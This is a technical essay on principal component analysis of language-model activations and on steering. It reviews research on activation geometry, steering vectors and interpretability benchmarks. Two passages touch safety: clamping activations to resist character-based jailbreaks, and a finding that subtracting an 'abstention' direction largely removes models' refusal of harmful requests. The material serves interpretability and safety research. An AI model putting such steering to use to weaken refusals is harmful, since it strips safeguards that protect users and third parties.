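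*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. If word statistics depend only on the angle between objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Storan, Tolias and Miolane reanalysed language model activations that earlier researchers had described as a sphere and found several levels of these harmonics in five of seven models.

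These results make a circle of months less informative about how a model works. A model could have one simply because it has learned which words occur together. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and others, in which a model represents cyclic concepts in circles but doesn't use the circles to compute.

### Telling a used circle from an artefact

Shuffling the labels is a good first control. Storan and colleagues compared the top four components of month embeddings with the two circles their theory predicts. The average cosine was 0.96 with the months in their true order and 0.35 with shuffled labels. This rules out a chance arrangement, but a random walk would pass a similar test because its neighbouring points are also close together.

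You can check that a loop closes by measuring distances in the full activation space. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest closed route through their seven mean vectors visits the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible closed routes through seven points, so this would rarely happen by chance. For any ordered set of items, it also makes sense to run PCA on a random walk of the same length and compare its shape and shares of variance with those of the items.

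Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a circle or the circle is merely present in the activations. For example, moving an activation to Thursday's position on a weekday circle should produce the answer for Thursday, and moving it the same distance in an unrelated direction should not. The interventions by Engels and colleagues and by Gurnee and colleagues meet the first requirement. A claim that the points between the labelled ones also have a meaning needs a separate test. Gupta and colleagues ran such a test on the weekday circle using time of day, and the circle failed.

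### Clusters with their own subspaces

If activations form clusters, a single set of principal components can capture the differences between clusters but fail to identify the directions in which each cluster varies. Suppose half of the tokens are centred on (10, 0, 0) and vary only along the second axis, while the other half are centred on (−10, 0, 0) and vary only along the third, both with variance 1. PC1 explains 99% of the variance but only separates the two clusters. One number is enough to describe the variation within each cluster, but the overall variance along both the second and third axes is ½, so PC2 and PC3 can be any rotation of those two axes.

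You also can't recognise clusters from the components themselves. Dyer and Kording show three datasets with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, several separate clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit many small subspaces with a mixture of factor analysers. The method assumes that each activation comes from one of K regions, and that in region k it has the form

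x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the region's centroid, W_k is a d × 10 matrix, z contains ten normally distributed local coordinates, and ε is noise that is independent across the activation's coordinates. The activations in the region are then normally distributed with covariance W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share.

Given a new activation, the method calculates the probability that it came from each region, based on how common the region is and how well its cloud fits. This probability is the region's responsibility, R_k. The method then estimates the local coordinates ẑ_k in each region and reconstructs the activation as

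x ≈ R_1(μ_1 + W_1ẑ_1) + … + R_K(μ_K + W_Kẑ_K).

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each mixture, they chose the starting centroids by clustering 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to make 100 million activations as likely as possible under the mixture. With 32,000 regions, a mixture for one layer of Llama has 352,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, while SVD produces at most 4,096 such vectors.

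Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose local coordinates reflected the word's context. Others were broad, such as one for films, whose local coordinates separated genres. In Gemma, mixtures with more regions had mostly narrow ones, while in Llama most regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000. A concept such as emotion was spread over several neighbouring regions, so a region, like a singular vector, is not guaranteed to be a feature.

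Steering also works differently with regions. A centroid is a location, so Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way towards it, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ_k for some α between 0 and 1. They treat the columns of W_k as ordinary directions and add multiples of them to x. In their tests, steering with centroids usually worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features.

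The method shares some of SVD's ambiguities and adds another. Its noise matrix Ψ is diagonal in the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary, so rotating the stream could change the fitted regions. Giving every coordinate the same noise variance would avoid this.

The ten axes within a region can be rotated freely, like those of a rank-k reconstruction, because replacing W_k with W_kQ for any rotation Q leaves W_kW_kᵀ unchanged. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that only the local subspace is meaningful, but they also had a language model label the individual axes, and it found a pattern in almost all of them. A rotated set of axes might well have received equally sensible labels. An SVD of each W_k would select one set, but that choice would be no better justified than using SVD to choose axes for the whole layer.

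## What does the method find when the inputs are chosen to isolate one property?

On ordinary text, the directions of highest variance can reflect the mean, attention sinks or word statistics. Choosing inputs that differ mainly in one property makes the top component more likely to reflect that property. This is a form of supervision even without labels, because whoever chooses the inputs already has the property in mind.

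Suppose a property adds the vector δ to a share p of the activations, independently of everything else. If S_0 is the covariance of everything else, the activations have covariance S_0 + p(1 − p) δδᵀ. A property present in 1% of activations therefore adds a variance of 0.0099‖δ‖² along its direction. If it is present in half of them, it adds 0.25‖δ‖², about 25 times as much.

Pairing the inputs can help even more. If two inputs are alike except for the property, subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever they share. For example, suppose δ has length 4, the topic of the text adds a variance of 10 along a perpendicular direction, and unrelated variation adds 1 in every direction. If the inputs in each pair share a topic, the average squared projections are:

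| Rows | Along δ | Along the topic direction | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, property on 1% of rows, centred | 1.16 | 11 | topic |
| Activations, property on half of the rows, centred | 5 | 11 | topic |
| Paired differences, not centred | 18 | 2 | property |
| Paired differences, centred | 2 | 2 | none (tie) |

Rows can also be directions already extracted from several datasets, or averages over many inputs of one kind, such as one character's answers.

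### The centring trap

Centring does so much damage in the last row of the table because the mean of the differences is the effect you are looking for. Write each difference as d_i = δ + e_i, where the deviations e_i average zero and have covariance S_d. Then

(1/n) (d_1d_1ᵀ + … + d_nd_nᵀ) = S_d + δδᵀ.

Uncentred SVD uses this whole matrix, but PCA uses only S_d. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the extreme case in which every pair differs by the same vector. S_d is then zero, so PCA cannot identify a direction, although averaging the differences gives that vector.

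You can avoid this problem by skipping the centring or by flipping the order of each pair at random. Flipping changes d_i to −d_i, which leaves d_id_iᵀ unchanged but makes the mean nearly zero, so centring removes only about 1/n of δδᵀ on average. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) includes a version that makes the mean exactly zero by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both activations, which leaves d_i/2 and −d_i/2. The second-moment matrix is then a quarter of S_d + δδᵀ.

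The blog post *Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes what happens without such a step. To get a vector for one concept, bamdad paired a fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans", with prompts about a list of other words and ran a steering library's PCA on the differences. Since one side of each pair never changed, S_d was the covariance of the other side. At every layer, the vector had a cosine of 1.000 with the first component of the other prompts alone, so it had almost nothing to do with oceans. Vectors computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for difference-in-means. The library also used randomised SVD without a fixed seed, so for weak concepts, repeated runs on identical data gave vectors with cosines of 0.52 to 0.90 with each other.

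*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes centring the differences, combining the top k components and scaling the combination to the length of the mean difference, δ. The scaling restores the length of δ but not its direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes better use of centred PCA by keeping δ and using the components only to describe how individual differences vary around it.

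Using the uncentred matrix doesn't guarantee that you find δ. If δ = (1, 0) and S_d = diag(1, 4), the uncentred matrix is S_d + δδᵀ = diag(2, 4), and its top direction, (0, 1), is still perpendicular to δ.

### Linear artificial tomography

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), an influential method based on differences between activations. To find a direction for truthfulness, for example, they put each text into a template that asks how truthful it is and record the activation at the last token. They then pair the texts, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, scale the differences to length one and run PCA on them. They call the first principal component the "reading vector" and use labels only to choose its sign. They report that 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough.

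By default, Zou and colleagues pair the texts at random. The order within each pair is then random, so the differences average about zero and centring is harmless. But random pairing achieves little, because if two activations are independent and have covariance S, their difference has covariance 2S, and PCA would return the same components as it would without pairing, apart from the scaling. Pairing helps if the two texts share something that subtraction can cancel, and Zou and colleagues found that it could improve results in such cases.

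For behaviours such as honesty, they run the same text after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so each pair has a natural order. They then multiply every other difference by −1 so that centring does not remove the shared difference δ. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) omits this step when it describes LAT as subtracting one hidden state from the other, centring the differences and applying PCA. If every pair has the same order, that procedure discards δ.

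In LAT's original tests, the reading vector averaged 68% accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks across three LLaMA-2 models. Few-shot prompting, which includes some solved examples in the prompt, averaged 62%. A small fraction of LAT runs did much worse, which Zou and colleagues attribute to superficial features that happened to vary in the few examples used. They also note that accurate predictions establish only a correlation.

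### Comparison with difference-in-means

Im and Li compared steering vectors on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. The test questions had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Averaging their accuracy figures over the behaviours gives:

| Steering vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 75% |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 57% |
| PC1 of the paired differences | 53% |
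| PC1 of the activations themselves | 53% |

These results probably understate how well PCA can work. Im and Li describe PCA on centred differences without flipping any pairs, so PC1 could not use δ. They also scaled the PCA vectors to length one and multiplied them by at most 3, but left the difference-in-means vector at its natural length. The PCA vectors may have been too short to change the answers.

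They also prove that the mean difference is the vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where h₊ and h₋ are the activations with and without the behaviour. This is the standard result that a mean minimises squared error. It doesn't follow that the same vector has the best effect on the model's answers.

There is a better argument for difference-in-means when data are scarce. Suppose the deviations e_i are independent noise with equal variance in every direction. Let ℓ be ‖δ‖² divided by that variance, and let γ = d/n. For large d and n, the squared cosine between δ and the difference-in-means is about 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). For uncentred SVD, Johnstone and Paul's formula for the spiked covariance model applies, so the squared cosine is zero unless ℓ exceeds √γ. With 128 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, γ is 32, and the angles from δ are:

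| ℓ | Difference-in-means | Uncentred SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71° | 90° |
| 8 | 63° | 72° |
| 50 | 39° | 39° |

Difference-in-means does better on weak effects because it assumes that every row contains δ with the same sign and strength, whereas SVD estimates a separate strength for each row. For strong effects the two methods perform almost equally well, though neither is very accurate with so few pairs.

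SVD is still useful if you don't know which input in each pair has the property, because you then can't compute the difference-in-means. It also shows whether the differences share a second direction. If the pairs are labelled and you need only one direction, difference-in-means is safer, although *Dialz* (2025), another steering toolkit, uses PCA by default.

### Averages over images

Averaging can reduce unwanted variation without paired inputs. If each row is the average of m independent inputs of one kind, the covariance of the rows is the covariance between kinds plus 1/m of the covariance within kinds. These rows need centring because the aim is to find differences between them.

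Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered 3D models of chairs, cars and other objects from many angles and ran PCA on the activations these images produced in image classifiers. The top components mixed viewpoint with object style. Aubry and Russell then averaged the activations for each viewpoint over all objects, and for each object over all viewpoints. PCA on each set of averages gave separate components for viewpoint and style.

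If F is a centred activation, this amounts to writing

F = viewpoint average + style average + remainder.

Since Aubry and Russell rendered every object from every viewpoint, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. They repeated the analysis for position and size in the image, which they also treated as aspects of viewpoint. In the classifier AlexNet, viewpoint accounted for 26% of the variance at an earlier layer and 16% at a later one, while style rose from 28% to 49% and the remainder fell from 45% to 35%. The remainder contains effects that depend on the particular combination of object and viewpoint, so PCA on the averages can't find them.

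Even if only one property varies, it may not have a single direction. Aubry and Russell also ran three classifiers on 1,331 images, each of one uniform colour. Colour has three dimensions, but explaining 95% of the variance took about 20 components. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, the top two components arranged the colours roughly in a colour wheel.

You can also restrict the variation by choosing a layer that responds to only a few properties. The first layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 respond largely to edges and colour contrasts, so Dey, Taylor and colleagues could use ordinary photographs in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They were looking for tuning dimensions, a neuroscience term for properties of the stimulus that account for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. They recorded one activation vector for each of a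 million photographs and applied PCA and ICA. They then generated images to match points along each component and looked for what changed.

Dey and colleagues first tried this on an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that differed only in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, while ICA recovered all three. They suggest that PCA missed angle because its components have to be orthogonal. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA with 16 components found five of the seven expected properties, missing edge frequency and the contrast between green and red. In the second layer it missed only the green–red contrast. ICA found all seven in both layers.

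They had no numerical test of whether a component matched a property. They judged the images by eye while knowing which properties they hoped to find, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They also didn't intervene on the components, so the components remain candidate feature directions.

### Averages over characters and emotions

Lu and colleagues had a better check on their label for the first component (PC1) of the role averages. They projected the default Assistant's average activation onto the role components. On PC1, it lay within 3% of one end of the range, while on the next nine components it was at least 27% of the range away from either end. When they replaced the 275 roles with 240 character traits, PC1 again ran from traits they expected in the Assistant, such as "methodical", to traits such as "flippant".

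The same procedure worked less well on Llama 3.1 70B. The default Assistant didn't lie at one end of PC1, and steering with PC1 had ambiguous effects. The difference-in-means vector still worked, presumably because it is defined using the Assistant. PC1 of the role averages is an Assistant direction only if the characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

Another intervention revealed a difference between the vectors even in models where PC1 had the expected meaning. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for an activation's projection onto a unit vector v. Whenever h · v falls below τ, they replace h with

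h + (τ − h · v) v,

which raises the projection to τ and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, that ask the model to play a harmful character. Using the difference-in-means vector at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, they reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. PC1 was less effective in both models, so a high cosine between two vectors doesn't mean you can substitute one for the other in every intervention.

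In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. They then removed the top principal components of its activations on emotionally neutral text from the resulting vectors, to reduce the influence of unrelated content.

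In a PCA of the 171 vectors, the first component (PC1) explained 26% of the variance and the second (PC2) explained 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in another study, PC1 had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness, and PC2 had a correlation of 0.66 with rated intensity. At some layers, intensity was spread over PC2 and PC3. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising, and expect that a simple text-embedding model would produce something similar from the same stories.

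They also tested whether emotion vectors influence the model's stated preferences between activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The scores use the Elo system from chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. This is good evidence that the model uses those two directions, but it doesn't test PC1 directly, because a pleasantness axis could summarise many separate emotion features without being a feature itself.

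### Directions from several datasets

A dataset meant to isolate one property rarely isolates it completely. If the true statements in a dataset are also longer than the false ones, δ is the sum of a truth direction and a length direction. Neither SVD nor difference-in-means can separate the two, even with more data. One remedy is to extract a direction from each of several datasets with different confounds, stack the directions as rows of a matrix, and look for what they have in common.

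Suppose you have K directions of length one, each of which combines a common direction s with a confound of its own. If the confounds are at right angles to s and to one another, and every pair of directions has cosine c, the first singular vector v_1 satisfies

cos²(v_1, s) = Kc/(1 + (K − 1)c).

With c = 0.4, a single dataset's direction is 51° from s. Stacking three of these directions brings v_1 within 35° of s, and stacking ten brings it within 21°. Centring is a problem here too. Every row contains the same amount of s, so subtracting the mean row would remove s completely and leave only the confounds.

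Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used this design to study abstention, where a model declines to answer because it can't answer reliably. In each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each of three benchmarks, which contained questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. They then scaled the three vectors to length one, stacked them and applied SVD without centring.

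The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, and the first component held 55% to 67% of the energy. Any three vectors of equal length would give a share of at least 33%, even if they were unrelated, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Lim and colleagues warn that SVD always returns a leading component. In their models, this component was almost identical to the average of the three vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.99. They prefer SVD because vectors that point in opposite directions would cancel in an average. But if the vectors did point in opposite directions, adding the component would push the model towards abstaining on one benchmark and towards answering on another, so it wouldn't be a common abstention direction.

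The steering results are stronger evidence. On questions the models had originally tried to answer, adding the direction raised the abstention rate to 78–100% on the three benchmarks. The rate reached 88–93% on TriviaQA, which Lim and colleagues hadn't used to find the direction. A random direction of the same length raised the rate to at most 13% across the benchmarks. In Qwen 3.5, however, most of these abstentions were partial, meaning the model expressed doubt but still gave an answer.

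Subtracting the direction instead reduced abstention, though the control makes this result less clear. On unanswerable questions where the models had originally abstained, the abstention rate fell from 100% to between 7% and 22%, depending on the model. But a random direction also reduced it, to between 58% and 82%. Because the rate started at 100%, any disturbance could only lower it. Lim and colleagues used just one random direction per model, so it is hard to know how much such controls vary.

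Subtracting the direction also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, even though the data used to find it contained no such requests. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful prompts, but after the subtraction they refused between 0% and 28%. To test whether this came from overlap with a refusal direction, Lim and colleagues extracted one separately and removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along it. Subtracting what remained had a much weaker effect in Qwen and Gemma but almost the same effect in Llama, which refused 13% of the prompts instead of 12%. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to withhold answers rather than abstention alone.

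## How does it compare with other methods in tests?

In several of those studies, a difference-in-means vector did at least as well as the first principal component, but each study covered only a few properties. Larger tests compare PCA with other methods across many concepts, tasks or models. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well single directions detect a concept and steer a model towards it. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures, with PCA as a baseline. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of an activation that carries one step of a model's reasoning. Delisle and Tan compared reconstruction errors in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

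"PCA" refers to something different in each of these tests, so its scores aren't comparable between them.

| Test | Rows of the matrix | Components used | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | tokens from 72 texts about one concept | the first | detection and steering |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 200 million activations | all, or a few chosen with labels | reconstruction, readability, detection and others |
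| Mueller and colleagues | activations on the prompts of one task | any subset, chosen by training | predicted changes in the model's answer |
| Delisle and Tan | tokens from Wikipedia articles | 64 | reconstruction outside PC1 |

### Reconstruction

The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no 64-dimensional subspace reconstructs a centred activation matrix better than its first 64 principal components. An SAE can still do better with 64 numbers per token, because it can use a different subspace for each token. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had four times as many directions as the layer had dimensions (3,072 for GPT-2) and used 64 of them at a time. They reconstructed the variance outside PC1 better than rank-64 PCA, even though they also had to reconstruct PC1, which PCA does with a single component.

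The SAEs also beat a stronger baseline, which picks the best 64 principal components separately for each token. Because the components are orthogonal, these are the ones with the largest absolute coordinates. This baseline also chooses directions token by token, so the SAEs' advantage must come partly from the directions themselves, which are more numerous and needn't be orthogonal. The SAEs still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, depending on the model (about 14% for GPT-2).

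Counting only the coefficients slightly understates the information an SAE needs to reconstruct a token, because it leaves out which 64 of the 3,072 directions to use. Recording that choice takes up to about 440 bits, as much as 14 more coefficients at 32 bits each. Choosing 64 of GPT-2's 768 principal components for each token takes about 310 bits. Rank-64 PCA needs no extra bits because it uses the same 64 components for every token.

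Karvonen and colleagues instead keep every principal component, so their PCA baseline only rotates the axes and reconstructs activations perfectly. It uses nearly all of its coordinates on every token, while their SAEs use between 20 and 1,000 features. Sparsity doesn't guarantee insight either. They point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token without helping us understand the model.

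Among SAEs, too, better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives, but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.

PCA also has the advantage of being reproducible, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. It gives the same PC1 every time you run it on the same data, whereas SAEs trained from different starting points split PC1 among different features. Besides removing PC1 before training, Delisle and Tan tried penalizing the strengths of the active features. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in a second run from 6% to 95%, while the error outside PC1 stayed at about 14%.

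### Readability

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short description of a direction predicts where it is active. A language model reads passages on which the direction is strongly active and writes the description. A model then uses the description to predict the direction's activity on other passages.

Cunningham and colleagues used such scores in 2023 to argue for SAEs. In the residual stream of a small Pythia model, SAE features generally scored higher than principal components, ICA components, single coordinates and random directions. Karvonen and colleagues found the same advantage over principal components and single coordinates for a public set of SAEs trained on Gemma 2. In their version, GPT-4o mini is used to identify which of 14 passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, and four are selected because the feature is active on them.

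That question suits SAE features because each is exactly zero on most text. A principal component has a nonzero coordinate on practically every token, and you may need to look at both ends of it to understand what it represents, as with the axis from role-playing to Assistant-like. A low score might therefore mean that the component is hard to describe as either present or absent, even if its range of values has a clear meaning.

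High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. A 2025 paper by Heap and others reported that SAEs could get similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of this control on Pythia-1B, the SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the random one, and both scored far above single coordinates. Presumably a random network still carries information about which words are in the text, and a sparse dictionary can turn this into readable word features.

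Other measures did separate the two models. The SAEs for the trained model did much better at classifying texts using a few features. Those for the random model did about as well as single coordinates, or worse.

### Detecting a concept

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 texts that included it, and Gemma 2 wrote 72 ordinary answers for comparison. Most methods used these texts to find one direction in the residual stream at each of two layers, in both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models.

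To detect a concept in a new text, they projected each token onto the direction and combined the results into one number. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher number than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. To make the test harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

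| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
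| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA scored low on detection partly because of how Wu and colleagues applied it. They took only the texts that included the concept, subtracted the mean activation and kept the first component. The data therefore contained no contrast between texts with and without the concept, and subtracting the mean removed whatever the concept added equally to every token.

Wu and colleagues report that using both sets of texts made no significant difference. This is not very surprising, because adding texts without the concept doesn't necessarily increase the variance due to the concept. If the concept adds a vector δ to a share q of the activations, it contributes a variance of q(1 − q)‖δ‖². Adding an equal number of tokens from texts without the concept halves q, which increases this variance only if q was more than two thirds. If the concept affects 10% of the tokens in its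 own texts, its variance falls from 0.09‖δ‖² to about 0.05‖δ‖². With or without the added texts, everything else that varies between tokens, such as syntax and attention sinks, also contributes variance and may determine the top direction instead.

The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so unless someone uses labels to choose it, a component that separates the two kinds of text perfectly could score 0 instead of 1. Wu and colleagues call PCA's better-than-chance result impressive for an unsupervised method, but PCA did substantially worse when they made the concept rare, with about 1% of the texts containing it.

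A good detection score on this test can also mean less than it seems to. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so you can detect most of these concepts without looking inside the model.

In the two SAE rows, the dictionary is the same, but selecting a feature with the training texts instead of by its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues tested only the first component of PCA, so they made no such selection there.

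Karvonen and colleagues tested PCA more fairly. In 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text, they used labels to pick the SAE features or PCA components whose average activity differed most between classes. Choosing components this way closes only part of the gap, since SAEs still did better, and their lead over PCA grew substantially when the classifier could use five features instead of one.

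Some of their other measures are poorly suited to PCA. To remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, they first discard every feature active on more than 0.1% or 1% of ordinary text, which would rule out nearly all principal components. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

### Steering towards a concept

For the steering scores in the table, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a zero on any of them gets zero overall. For each concept, they picked the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score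 on the other half.

The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered slightly worse than PCA, probably because the best vector for measuring a feature generally isn't the best one for adding it, as in the example of two features 60° apart. Choosing SAE features for their detection score didn't improve steering either: the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Difference-in-means steered better than PCA and SAEs, but much worse than asking the model to include the concept.

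Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs did badly largely because their features had poor labels. They relabelled features with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. Finally, they set each feature to a fixed strength in Gemma 2 9B and rated the answers as Wu and colleagues had.

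On several sites, SAE steering scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method with a published score of about 0.6 on this model. Difference-in-means had scored between 0.16 and 0.32. Prompting remained better than SAEs. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did about as badly as before, so the improvement came from the new selection and labels.

I would take this as good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but not as a fair rematch.

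The new concepts may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with published scores for difference-in-means and LoRA on other concepts, instead of running those methods on the new ones. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of factor analysers, which divide activation space into regions. In Gemma 2 2B, moving activations towards the centre of a region achieved a median score about twice that of SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median was about a third higher than that of SAE features, despite a poor result at one layer. Prompting and ReFT-r1 scored higher still.

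Shafran and colleagues started from a region, described it, and checked whether steering produced what they had described. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise tested features on labels chosen to fit those features. Wu and colleagues tested whether PCA could produce a direction for a concept that someone else had chosen. A principal component may well do better if you can first work out what it represents, as Lu and colleagues did with their characters.

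### Locating a step in the model's reasoning

Mueller and colleagues set a stricter causal test. They start with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, then look for the part of an activation that represents one of the hypothesis's variables. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units column. If you replace the part that represents the carried one with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the predicted answer.

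PCA and SAEs only supply the axes here. A separate training step, which uses the hypothesis as supervision, selects the components or features to replace. Mueller and colleagues apply the same selection to the activation's original coordinates. They also test distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own orthogonal directions for each variable, and a baseline that replaces the whole vector. These are some of the scores, averaged over layers:

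| Variable | Model | Single coordinates | PCA | SAE | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 | 47 |
| Answer letter, simple colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 | 61 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 | 48 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 | 47 |
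| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 37 | 38 | 54 | 35 |

In general, neither principal components nor SAE features beat single coordinates. This is a poor result for both methods, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle. DAS usually did better than single coordinates, so these activations do contain more useful directions, but ranking directions by variance doesn't find them.

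There are a few exceptions. PCA did slightly better than single coordinates at locating the position of the right answer to science questions, by one point in Gemma and three in Llama. It beat SAEs by 8 to 17 points on every variable in that task, but SAEs did slightly better than PCA on the facts about cities.

PCA did especially badly on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples were too few to estimate good components. If each example contributes one activation, PCA can find at most 99 components, which cover only a small part of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs didn't have this problem, because other researchers had already trained them on far more text.

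The choice of layer matters too. At the best layer, replacing the whole vector gave the predicted answer letter on 100% of Gemma's colour questions, compared with 96% for PCA. The activation at that layer presumably carries little else that affects the answer, so a high score there doesn't show that a method can separate one variable from another. The questions about cities are a harder test because a replacement has to change, say, the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answer about the language.

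Shafran and colleagues ran their mixtures on the city facts and on the position variable from the colour questions. Averaging their best-layer results over both tasks and two models gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DAS | 77.5 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 71.5 |
| Single coordinates | 68.9 |
| PCA | 64.5 |
| SAE | 62.8 |

The mixtures beat PCA in seven of the eight comparisons. Small differences may not mean much, because Shafran and colleagues scored their own method on the benchmark's validation data and copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues.

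They also repeated the test in Gemma using only the centres of the regions. The scores for city facts barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. Gemma therefore seems to encode a city's continent, country and language mostly by which region the activation is in, while it encodes answer position by directions within a region.
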